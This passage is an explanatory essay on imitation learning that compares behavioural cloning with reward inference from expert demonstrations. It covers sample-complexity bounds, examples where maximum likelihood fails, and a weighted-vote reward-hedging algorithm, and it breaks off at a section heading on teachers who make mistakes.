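# Learning a Reward or a Full Generative Model from Expert Demonstrations: Data Needs and Consequences for Reward Inference

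## What can be learned from an expert's demonstrations?

In machine learning, a program can learn a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. This is called learning from demonstrations, or, by many researchers, imitation learning. The expert may be a helicopter pilot, a taxi driver or someone who writes model answers for a chatbot. The approach is attractive when a task is easier to show than to spell out. Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians, but would find it hard to write down how much weight each one gets. Demonstrating driving to a young adult is far more natural than listing those weights.

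A program can learn different things from the same recordings of an expert. It can model everything the expert does, including habits and quirks, or it can assume that the expert has a goal and look for behaviour that achieves it, in whatever style. Pursuing the goal can require far fewer recordings than copying the behaviour, but only under certain conditions. The example of a student who learns mathematics from worked solutions introduces the terms needed to state those conditions.

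### One question, one answer

A student has a book of problems, each followed by a teacher's solution. Each problem with its solution is a demonstration, and the teacher is the demonstrator, or expert. The exam will have new problems of the same kind.

Each problem is a situation $x$, and each written solution is an action $y$. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. For example, the teacher's policy for $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ might be to factorise 70% of the time, use the quadratic formula 25% of the time and complete the square 5% of the time. A reward function scores how good an action is in a situation. Here $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a solution that earns full marks and 0 for any other, though scores in between are possible. Many solutions can score 1. If a solution has ten lines and each line has two equally good wordings, there are 1,024 ways to write it using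 the same method.

The value of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it earns on average, over problems drawn from some source $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's own random choices:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x} \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the probability that problem $x$ comes up.

With marks of 0 and 1, this is just the fraction of problems the student gets right.

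A task with one situation, one action and one score is called a contextual bandit. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) model question answering this way in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. They ask for a learner whose value is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator gets 98% of problems right and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the learner has to get at least 93% right. The learner has to do this by seeing the demonstrator's solutions without their scores, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it would receive a score for each of its own attempts.

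### Many steps

Driving does not fit this picture, because each action changes the situation in which the driver takes the next one. The usual model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the learner has acted, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A demonstration is then a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The value of a policy becomes the expected total reward along a trajectory,

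$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Mathematics also fits the multi-step picture if the student writes one line at a time. The state is the problem plus the lines so far, the action is the next line, and the reward is the mark given at the end. The expert value function gives the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and then acting as the expert does. For example, if the student opens with a clumsy substitution, the expert value of that line is the chance that the teacher, taking over from there, would still reach a full-mark solution.

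A learner that copies an expert's demonstrations may make an early mistake and reach a state that the demonstrations don't cover. It then has no example to follow.

### Copying the expert, matching the expert, finding the reward

The student could try to write exactly as the teacher writes, with the same methods in the same proportions and the same fondness for "hence". What comes out is a generative model of the demonstrator, a model fitted to reproduce the whole distribution of the teacher's behaviour. (In reinforcement learning theory "generative model" often means a simulator of the environment, which is a different thing.) The standard method is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, usually by maximum likelihood. From a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the learner picks the one that gives the observed solutions the highest probability.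 That is the same as picking the policy with the smallest value of

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

This sum over the $m$ solutions in the book is the log-loss, so "maximum likelihood" and "log-loss minimisation" are two names for the same rule. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse this version of behavioural cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*.

Apprenticeship learning seeks a policy that earns as much of the unknown reward as the demonstrator does, whether or not it acts in the same way. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would achieve this, but copying isn't necessary. For example, on an exam made up of quadratics with whole-number roots, a student who always factorises can do as well as the teacher. Yet maximum likelihood rules out that student's policy if the teacher's demonstrations include even one solution by the quadratic formula, because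 the policy gives that solution a probability of zero.

The most ambitious goal is to infer a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes it as the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, since it takes behaviour as input and produces a reward. A learner that recovered the true reward could in principle outperform a demonstrator who makes mistakes. But the same demonstrations can fit several rewards. If a teacher's worked solutions always show every intermediate step, the marking scheme may reward those steps, or the teacher may include them out of habit. The solutions are also consistent with a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good.

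A learner can match the expert's performance without identifying the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm proposes a reward at each round and finds a good policy for it. They guarantee that the final policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, but they state that the algorithm may never find that reward. The use of an inverse reinforcement learning step is therefore not evidence that a method recovers the expert's true reward.

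Papers use these names inconsistently. Abbeel and Ng apply "apprenticeship learning" to any learning from an expert, including direct mimicry. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2019) describes apprenticeship learning as recovering a reward and then training on it, in contrast to behavioural cloning. Only the narrower meaning, doing as well as the expert by whatever means, keeps the aims distinct.

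### Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is therefore a policy, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition rule adds that token to the end of the text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take prompts with expert-written answers and adjust the model to lower its log-loss on those answers.

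Token-by-token training is equivalent to maximum likelihood on whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36, and the log-losses of the tokens add up to the log-loss of the answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the entire answer as one action and the problem as a contextual bandit.

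They also argue that fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the distribution of its demonstrators' answers, while the people who deploy it mostly want one good answer to each question. Their example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where any complete and correct solution earns full marks regardless of whose style it resembles. The argument seems right for mathematics, but less obviously right when the task is to imitate a particular person's writing style.

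### How many demonstrations are enough?

Sample complexity is the number of demonstrations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence.

Suppose the student has a list of 1,000 candidate policies, each of which gives one definite solution to every problem, and the teacher's policy is on the list. The student reads the teacher's solutions to $m$ randomly chosen problems and adopts any candidate that agrees with all of them. Call a candidate bad if it differs from the teacher on more than 10% of problems. A bad candidate agrees with all $m$ solutions with probability at most $0.9^m$, so the chance that any bad candidate does so is at most $1000 \times 0.9^m$. At $m = 94$, this bound is just below 5%. So 94 demonstrations are enough for the student to agree with the teacher on at least 90% of problems, with 95% confidence.

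Now let the list grow to a million. The same sum gives 160. A list a thousand times longer costs 66 more demonstrations, because what enters the calculation is the logarithm of the number of candidates, or log-cardinality. In general, for error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a neural network, the log-cardinality is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues point out that a network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each has at most $2^{32N}$ possible settings, so its log-cardinality is at most $32N$ bits. For a policy with 1,000 such parameters, the calculation above gives about 210,000 demonstrations, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. It is an upper bound that holds whatever the problems are and whichever candidate is the true one,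 so it is useful for comparing sets of assumptions but not for forecasting how many demonstrations a developer will need. Developers regularly fine-tune networks with billions of parameters on far fewer examples than that.

The guarantees here assume realizability, meaning that the learner's class of candidates contains the true one, in this case the expert's policy. If the expert does something that no candidate policy would do, the demonstrations may rule out every candidate, and the guarantees no longer apply. Some theorems relax this assumption. Foster, Block and Misra work mainly with finite, realizable policy classes but also give guarantees for infinite classes that don't contain the expert's policy. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions and lane position, and show that if this is only approximately true, the loss in performance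 is at most proportional to the approximation error.

A learner can make assumptions about either the demonstrator's policy or the reward, and this choice is central to learning from demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues compare a learner who assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class, with no restriction on the reward, to one who assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class, with no restriction on how the demonstrator chooses among good answers. For a student learning from a teacher's answers, the first assumption means knowing roughly how this teacher writes, and the second means knowing roughly what examiners accept.

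The calculation above for policies does not carry over to rewards. A reward function that gives every action the maximum reward is consistent with any number of correct demonstrations, so eliminating the candidates that conflict with the demonstrations will not identify the right one. A learner with a short list of candidate rewards needs a better way to use that list.

### Demonstrations are not interactions

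Papers on imitation use "sample efficiency" to mean either needing few demonstrations, which take the expert's time, or needing few interactions with the environment, which are the steps the learner takes while practising. For a student, a demonstration is another worked solution to read, and interactions are practice attempts that nobody marks.

Blondé and Kalousis state that the sample efficiency in their title refers to interactions with the environment, and that learning from fewer demonstrations is not their main concern. They start from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner for behaviour the classifier mistakes for the expert's. That method needs many interactions, and their version reduces the number by up to several orders of magnitude.

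Abbeel and Ng count expert demonstrations rather than interactions with the environment. Their sample complexity theorem bounds the number of expert trajectories, and the bound grows only slightly faster than the number of features in the reward. In their grid-world experiments, the algorithm already had an exact model of the environment, so it could compute a new policy for every reward it proposed without more demonstrations. A method can therefore need few demonstrations but many interactions, or the reverse, and a comparison between two papers means little until it is clear which number each one reports. The distinction matters less for language models, because they can practice without an outside environment, using only computing time.

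### Where the argument began

The idea that it might be better to learn a reward came before any theorem about it. Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page conference abstract. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell was thinking of models of human and animal behaviour, where rewards are hard to specify by hand, and also held that a reward transfers to new circumstances more readily than a policy.

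Two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell ranked the reward above the policy as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Later authors keep repeating this claim, which Ng and Russell offered as a reason to study the problem and did not prove. Their results describe all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and provide three algorithms for choosing among them. Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim in 2004, calling it a "presupposition" on which the whole of reinforcement learning rests.

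A reward can be a shorter description of a task than a policy. "Full marks for a complete and correct solution" is shorter than any account of how a particular teacher writes. But the reward is shorter partly because it leaves out information needed to produce behaviour. The learner also needs to know how the environment responds to actions, and then has to find actions that score well, which can be the hard part in mathematics. For some tasks, the policy is the shorter description. "Always use the quadratic formula" may be shorter than a marking scheme that covers every acceptable solution.

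A succinct reward also does not by itself mean fewer demonstrations. A description of $b$ bits picks out one of at most $2^b$ candidates, so a short description means a small class of rewards, with log-cardinality at most $b$ in base 2. Whether a learner who never sees reward values can benefit from that small class is a separate question. It took until 2025 for Joshi and colleagues to set out when, in one-step tasks, such a learner can benefit even though maximum likelihood fails.

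## Why might a reward need fewer demonstrations than a generative model?

Suppose an expert walks across a grid of 100 by 100 squares and always ends on the same square, wherever the walk begins. Three recorded walks from different corners suggest where the expert is heading. But the expert's policy has an entry for each of the 10,000 squares, and three direct walks cross at most about 600 of them. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) use an expert of this kind in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* to argue for learning a reward. They note that a few trajectories may reveal the probable goal, and they call learning the policy directly "much less efficient".

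The set of possible goals can have a much smaller log-cardinality than the set of possible policies. On a grid of 10,000 squares where any square could be the goal, identifying the goal takes about 13 bits. With four possible moves on each square, there are $4^{10{,}000}$ deterministic policies, and identifying one takes 20,000 bits. A learner that has identified the goal still has to work out the routes to it.

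This comparison overstates the reward's advantage, because the learner may not need to consider every policy on the grid. Suppose the learner knows that the expert always walks horizontally and then vertically. Then there is one candidate policy for each goal, and finding the policy is no harder than finding the goal. The reward has an advantage only if the learner doesn't know which of the equally good routes the expert will take. More than $10^{58}$ shortest routes join opposite corners of this grid.

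Inverse reinforcement learning narrows a large policy class to the policies that are optimal or nearly optimal under some reward in a relatively small class. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists this first among the method's benefits. How much it helps depends on how many policies remain. Joshi and colleagues show that infinitely many can remain in tasks with one question and one answer, even when the learner knows the reward exactly.

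### Two assumptions about what the learner knows

In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the choice between an assumption about the policy and one about the reward looks like this.

| | Demonstrator class assumption | Reward class assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner knows | The demonstrator's policy is in a known class $\Pi$ | The true reward is in a known class $\mathcal{R}$ |
| What can be anything at all | The reward | The demonstrator's policy |
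| What should be small | The log-cardinality of $\Pi$ | The log-cardinality of $\mathcal{R}$ |

In both cases, the goal is still to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any distribution of questions.

Neither assumption connects the reward to the demonstrator's behaviour. To compare them, Joshi and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning it gives only answers with the highest possible reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and every question has at least one correct answer, an optimal demonstrator is always correct. The reward class assumption then restricts the demonstrator's policy, which must put all its probability on answers that are correct under some reward in $\mathcal{R}$. The set of all such policies is $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$.

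### How many policies fit one reward?

If question $x$ has $k_x$ correct answers under a given reward, an optimal demonstrator can divide its probability among them in any proportions. Its policy therefore has $k_x - 1$ free parameters for each question, so infinitely many policies are optimal for the same reward if any question has at least two correct answers.

The number is enormous even for a much simpler kind of demonstrator, who settles on some of the correct answers to each question and chooses among those with equal probability. The number of such policies is

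$$\prod_x \left(2^{k_x} - 1\right).$$

For 100 questions with 10 correct answers each, there are $1023^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{301}$. The log-cardinality is about 1,000 bits even though there is only one reward, and it doubles if the number of questions doubles. For the ten-line solution with 1,024 possible wordings, a single question gives $2^{1024} - 1$ policies.

These counts assume the learner knows nothing about the demonstrator except that the answers are correct. Real teachers have habits, and a teacher who writes "hence" in one solution will probably write it in the next. A learner who could capture those habits in a small policy class would not need as many demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, but their view doesn't establish whether the reward models that developers actually train are smaller than their policies.

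### Turning a policy class into a reward class

There might still be small policy classes that no small reward class could replace. Joshi and colleagues rule this out for optimal demonstrators. For each policy $\pi$ in the class, they define an artificial reward:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(y \mid x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gives at most one reward per policy, and fewer if two policies give the same answers in different proportions.

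The teacher in the earlier example solves quadratics by factorising, using the formula or completing the square. The artificial reward is 1 for those three solutions and 0 for a solution by any other method, even one examiners would accept. It can be stricter than the true reward, but a high score under it still guarantees a high true value. If a learner scores at least $1-\varepsilon$ under the artificial reward, at least that fraction of its answers are ones the teacher might have given, and all of those are optimal. Each remaining answer loses at most 1 unit of true reward, so the learner's true value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible.

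An algorithm that can learn from optimal demonstrations whenever the reward class is small can also do so whenever the policy class is small, using no more demonstrations. The reverse doesn't hold, because one reward can correspond to infinitely many policies. Assuming a small reward class is therefore strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class.

The argument fails if the teacher makes mistakes. Suppose a teacher writes a particular wrong answer 1% of the time. The artificial reward for that answer is 1, so a student who always wrote it would have a perfect artificial score and a true score of zero. The construction is also of little use for ordinary language models. Their output layer gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the artificial reward would be 1 for everything. Such a model could be an exactly optimal demonstrator only if all answers were equally good.

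### Why maximum likelihood works with a small policy class

Maximum likelihood has a good guarantee under the demonstrator class assumption. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy of an optimal demonstrator, $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximum likelihood selects from a finite class $\Pi$ containing $\tilde\pi$, and $m$ the number of demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues, adapting earlier work on behavioural cloning, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

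$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m},$$

where the logarithm is natural. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, 636 demonstrations bring the error down to 0.1. With a million candidates, it takes 1,051. These figures are higher than the 94 and 160 from the elimination argument because the candidates may now choose at random among several answers, and a single demonstration seldom rules out a candidate of that kind.

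The proof begins by showing that the fitted policy is close to the teacher's. It measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_z \left(\sqrt{P(z)} - \sqrt{Q(z)}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ runs over pairs of a question and an answer. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often, while a candidate policy uses them 90% and 10% of the time. For each demonstration, take the square root of the candidate's probability divided by the teacher's. Its expected value is $\sum_z\sqrt{P(z)Q(z)} = 1 - D_H^2/2$, or about 0.894 here. For $m$ independent demonstrations, the expected value of the product is $0.894^m$. The candidate's likelihood is at least as high as the teacher's only if that product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability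 of this is at most $0.894^m$, which is about 1 in 70,000 after 100 demonstrations.

Adding up these chances over all the candidates introduces a factor of $|\Pi|$, and solving for the distance gives a bound proportional to $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m$. The constant in this argument is 2, smaller than the 6 in the more general theorem, which also covers infinite classes and classes that don't contain the true policy.

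A bound on the distance also bounds the lost reward. Any answer $z$ that the teacher never gives has $P(z)=0$, so it adds exactly $Q(z)$ to the squared distance. The fitted policy therefore gives such answers with total probability at most $D_H^2$. Every other answer it gives is one the teacher also gives, and an optimal teacher gives only the best answers. The fitted policy therefore loses reward with probability at most $D_H^2$, and loses at most 1 each time.

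If the teacher is not optimal, this last step fails, and the general bound is the square root of the one above. Reaching an error of 0.1 with 1,000 candidates then takes about 6,400 demonstrations. Both bounds grow with $|\Pi|$, so they guarantee nothing for the infinite class $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$.

### Two answers and two marking schemes

An empty guarantee doesn't prove that a method fails, but Joshi and colleagues give an example where maximum likelihood can fail with only two answers and two candidate rewards.

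Suppose every question has the same two possible answers, A and B. A strict marking scheme accepts only A, and a lenient one accepts both. The strict scheme is the true one, so the teacher always answers A. These demonstrations also fit the lenient scheme, so no number of them will rule it out.

Suppose the learner uses maximum likelihood to choose among all the policies compatible with either scheme. The likelihood is highest when the policy always answers A to questions in the book, but it doesn't depend on how the policy answers other questions. The learner may therefore end up with a policy that answers B to all of those, as the lenient scheme permits. With 1,000 demonstrations and a bank of 100,000 equally likely questions, such a policy is right at most 1% of the time. However many demonstrations there are, a large enough bank of questions gives the same result.

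But the policy that always answers A has the same likelihood as the bad one. Joshi and colleagues prove that *some* policy with the highest likelihood fails, and the outcome depends on how the learner breaks the tie. A neural network trained on 1,000 questions that all have the answer A would almost certainly keep answering A.

### Ten answers against eleven

One way to break the tie is to allow only one policy per reward, the one that chooses uniformly among the correct answers. The policy class is then no larger than the reward class. This solves the problem with A and B, because the strict scheme's policy gives each demonstration a probability of 1 and the lenient scheme's policy gives it 1/2. After ten demonstrations, the strict policy has 1,024 times the likelihood of the lenient one. A policy that spreads its probability over fewer answers gives each one a higher probability, which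 helps when the strict scheme is the true one.

Joshi and colleagues' other example shows the same effect when the narrower scheme is false. A question has 20 possible answers. The true scheme accepts 11 of them and a rival scheme accepts 10, with only one answer in common. The teacher always gives that answer. Each demonstration has probability 1/10 under the rival's uniform policy and 1/11 under the true scheme's, so after 100 demonstrations the rival's policy has nearly 14,000 times the likelihood of the true scheme's, and the gap grows with more demonstrations.

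Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival's policy, which chooses uniformly among ten answers, one of which is correct. It is right one time in ten, although the teacher is always right. With 1,000 answers against 1,001, it would be right one time in a thousand. This time the result doesn't depend on how ties are broken, because the rival's policy alone has the highest likelihood.

The failure occurs because the teacher doesn't choose uniformly, so the teacher's policy isn't in the class. If the teacher did choose uniformly among the 11 correct answers, one of the other ten would soon appear in the demonstrations, and the rival's policy would then have zero likelihood.

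Maximum likelihood over uniform policies still has a guarantee, but it is weak when questions have many correct answers. Let $\kappa$ be the largest number of correct answers that any candidate reward allows for one question. With 1,000 candidate rewards, about 100 demonstrations from an optimal teacher are enough, at 95% confidence, for the fitted policy to give some correct answer a probability of at least $1/\kappa$ on 90% of questions. When a solution has 1,024 acceptable wordings, $1/\kappa$ is less than 0.1%. Joshi and colleagues note that for essays, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with length.

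### Which likelihood methods fail?

In the A-and-B example, maximum likelihood is applied to every policy compatible with the reward class, and some of the best-fitting policies can be bad. In the example with ten and eleven answers, it is applied to uniform policies, and the single best-fitting policy is bad. Joshi and colleagues describe these policy classes as natural choices, but they don't prove that every likelihood method fails. Their guarantee shows that maximum likelihood works if a small policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.

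Supervised fine-tuning of a language model matches neither example closely. The model starts from pretraining, which affects how it answers questions outside the demonstrations, and it doesn't have to spread its probability evenly over all correct answers. A flexible network would learn to repeat the teacher's answer to the question with 20 possible answers, and would get full marks. The failures show that a small reward class does not guarantee that maximum likelihood will succeed, but they don't show that fine-tuning fails in practice.

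In both examples, the demonstrations contain all the information a better learner needs. Answer A is correct under both the strict and the lenient scheme, and the teacher's repeated answer is correct under both the true scheme and its rival. A learner could give an answer that every remaining candidate reward accepts, without deciding which reward is true. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm extends this idea to cases where no answer satisfies all the candidates, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards.

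### When one correct answer reveals too little

That logarithm can be large even when each question has only a few correct answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example resembling a multiple-choice test with options 1, 2 and 3. In all but one of the candidate answer keys, option 1 is correct on every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the remaining key, options 2 and 3 are always correct and option 1 is always wrong.

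A learner that saw the complete key for a single question would know which kind of test this is, and could then always be right by giving one fixed answer. But if the demonstrator never chooses 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s and cannot tell whether 1 is always right or always wrong. Choosing between 2 and 3 on a new question is no safer, since under most of the keys only one of them is correct. With infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough.

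This is consistent with the result for small reward classes, because a test with $n$ questions has $2^n + 1$ candidate keys, so the log-cardinality is about $n$ bits and grows with the test. Even when an infinite reward class is learnable, learning it from demonstrations can take many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that if each question has at most $\ell$ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ may have to grow like $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, whereas the number of examples needed with complete answer keys grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon$. With $\ell = 3$, halving the error could take eight times as many demonstrations. This is a worst case, and some classes of the same complexity need only about $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations.

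The reward class assumption also requires the true reward to be among the candidates. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study a learner who answers questions one at a time when no candidate is always right. They find a class of only three candidates for which the number of extra mistakes the learner makes, compared with the best candidate, grows in proportion to the number of questions.

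A question with three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3, illustrates the difficulty. Each of the three candidate keys accepts a different pair of answers. Suppose the examiner accepts 1 and 2 on two days out of three and only 3 on the remaining days, and a teacher who knows each day's key gives the three answers equally often. The demonstrations would look the same if the answers swapped roles, so the learner can't tell from them which answer to avoid. Guessing at random is wrong 4/9 of the time, while following the best candidate key is wrong 1/3 of the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for these three keys, an error rate at least 1/9 above that of the best key can persist at any sample size. Pour and colleagues show that if the learner also finds out whether its own answers were correct, the extra mistakes grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of questions.

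### When every answer is correct

The gap between the number of demonstrations needed to earn reward and the number needed to copy behaviour is widest when the only candidate reward accepts every answer to every question. Any policy then earns full reward, so the learner needs no demonstrations.

By contrast, no fixed number of demonstrations is enough to copy the demonstrator accurately on every set of questions. For any number $m$ of demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues consider $2m$ equally likely questions with two possible answers each. The demonstrator picks one answer to each question at random and always gives that answer. The demonstrations cover at most half of the questions. On the rest, the learner has no information about the demonstrator's choice, so the probability it gives to each answer will be off by 1/2 on average. Averaged over all the questions, the error is at least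 1/4. The result is similar for other standard measures of distance between distributions. With 1,000 demonstrations, the demonstrator's policy is one of $2^{2000}$ possibilities, while the reward class contains only one reward, so its log-cardinality is zero.

A method that works for every small reward class must therefore earn its reward without reproducing the demonstrator's distribution. The proof of the likelihood guarantee cannot be extended to this setting, because it bounds the loss in reward by the distance between the fitted policy and the demonstrator's. In this example, maximum likelihood earns full reward even though it completely fails to copy the demonstrator on unseen questions.

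## How can a learner match the expert without knowing the reward?

A learner that can't tell which of several candidate rewards is true can look for answers that score well under all of them. Joshi and colleagues call this reward hedging. Their algorithm works even when every possible answer is wrong under at least one candidate.

They start with an online setting, in which questions arrive one at a time. The learner answers each question and then sees the teacher's answer. Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was correct, and an answer that differs from the teacher's may be just as good. Suppose for now that all rewards are 0 or 1 and that the teacher is always right. A reward accepts an answer if it assigns that answer a 1, and rejects the answer if it assigns a 0.

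### A majority vote

In the simplest rule, the learner keeps a list of the rewards under which all the teacher's answers so far are correct, and gives the answer that is correct under the most rewards on the list. If some answer is correct under all of them, the learner picks such an answer and can't be wrong, because the true reward is on the list. If no such answer exists, the teacher's answer is wrong under at least one reward on the list, and the learner crosses that reward off. The learner can therefore make at most $|\mathcal{R}| - 1$ mistakes.

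With 1,000 rewards, that allows 999 mistakes, and the rule can lead the learner to make about half that many. Suppose each question has two possible answers. All the remaining rewards except the true one accept the first answer, and all but two false ones accept the second. The first answer wins the vote but is wrong. The teacher then gives the second answer, which eliminates only the two rewards that reject it. If each later question repeats this with a new pair of false rewards, the learner makes 499 mistakes in total. Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations this rule needs can grow in proportion to the number of rewards, and so exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model.

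### Doubling the weights

Their improved rule gives every reward a weight, which starts at 1. The learner gives the answer $\hat y$ for which the accepting rewards have the largest total weight. It then sees the teacher's answer $y$ and updates the weight of each reward:

$$w(r) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r \text{ rejects } y \\ 2\,w(r) & \text{if } r \text{ accepts } y \text{ but rejects } \hat y \\ w(r) & \text{if } r \text{ accepts both} \end{cases}$$

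The learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong, so it doubles the weight of every surviving reward under which the answer would be wrong. If the answer was wrong, the true reward's weight therefore doubles.

The new rule makes at most two mistakes on the questions that previously led to 499. After the first mistake, the true reward has weight 2, which is enough to tie the next vote. If the learner also gets that question wrong, its weight rises to 4, and the second answer wins every later vote.

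A smaller example shows all the weights. Every question has the possible answers a, b and c, and the second of four candidate rewards is the true one.

| Answers the reward accepts | Initial weight | After question 1 | After question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a and b (true) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b and c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On the first question, each answer has a total weight of 2. The learner breaks the tie by answering *c*, which is wrong, and the teacher answers *a*. Two rewards reject *a*, so their weights drop to zero. The other two accept *a* and reject *c*, so their weights double. On the second question, *a* has a weight of 4, *b* has 2 and *c* has 0. The learner answers *a*, which is right, and the teacher answers *b*. One of the two remaining rewards accepts only *a*, so its weight drops to zero. The other is the true reward, which accepts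 both *a* and *b*, so its weight stays at 2.

After the first question, the learner couldn't tell which of the two remaining rewards was true, but it didn't need to, because a is correct under both. It identified the true reward only because the teacher happened to answer b. If the teacher had always answered a, the learner could never have ruled out either reward, but it would have kept answering a and been right every time.

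### Why the number of mistakes is logarithmic

The proof compares the weight that each update adds with the weight it removes. Let $G$ be the total weight of the rewards that accept the teacher's answer but reject the learner's, $L$ the total weight of those that accept the learner's but reject the teacher's, and $C$ the total weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the largest accepting weight, so $L + C \ge G + C$, which gives $L \ge G$. Doubling adds $G$ to the total and zeroing removes at least $L$, so the total weight, which starts at $|\mathcal{R}|$, never increases.

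The true reward never drops to zero, because the teacher is always right, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$. A single weight can't exceed the total, so

$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With 1,000 candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, and with a million, at most 19. These limits don't depend on the number of questions or the number of possible answers.

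The same argument applies to any other reward that accepts all the demonstrations. The learner therefore makes few mistakes under all the rewards that might still be the true one, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

### From mistakes to demonstrations

The bound on mistakes holds for any sequence of questions, even one an opponent designs to be as hard as possible. To get a guarantee for new questions drawn at random, the learner goes through its $m$ demonstrations once and saves its current policy before each one. When a new question arrives, the learner answers with one of the $m$ saved policies, picked at random.

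Each of the $m$ saved policies answered one question before seeing the teacher's answer to it. Together the policies made at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, so their average error on those questions was at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|/m$. Their average error on new questions is probably similar. In general, random variation could add an error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, but the number of mistakes varies little when mistakes are rare. Joshi and colleagues use Freedman's inequality, which accounts for this low variance, to show that the added error is only of order $1/m$.

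Their theorem uses gentler updates, with factors of 1/2 and 3/2 in place of 0 and 2. For an optimal teacher $\tilde\pi$ and the learner's policy $\hat\pi$, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16\ln|\mathcal{R}| + 12\ln(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 1,000 rewards and 95% confidence, about 1,550 demonstrations bring the error down to 0.1. With a million rewards, it takes about 2,650. These figures don't depend on the number of questions. By comparison, a learner that only memorised the teacher's answers would need roughly 2.3 million demonstrations if there were a million equally likely questions, because many draws are repeats and it takes about that many to see 90% of the questions.

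The factor of 16 is large because the theorem holds for all the candidate rewards at once. For one true reward, fixed before the learner sees any data, the same proof gives a factor of 4, and about 720 demonstrations are enough. The guarantee for maximum likelihood required 636 with 1,000 candidate policies. So listing rewards instead of policies reduces the number of demonstrations needed only if the list of rewards is much shorter.

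The guarantee also holds when the teacher has no fixed policy. The teacher can change style halfway through the book, or several teachers can take turns, as long as every answer is optimal and the questions are independent draws.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

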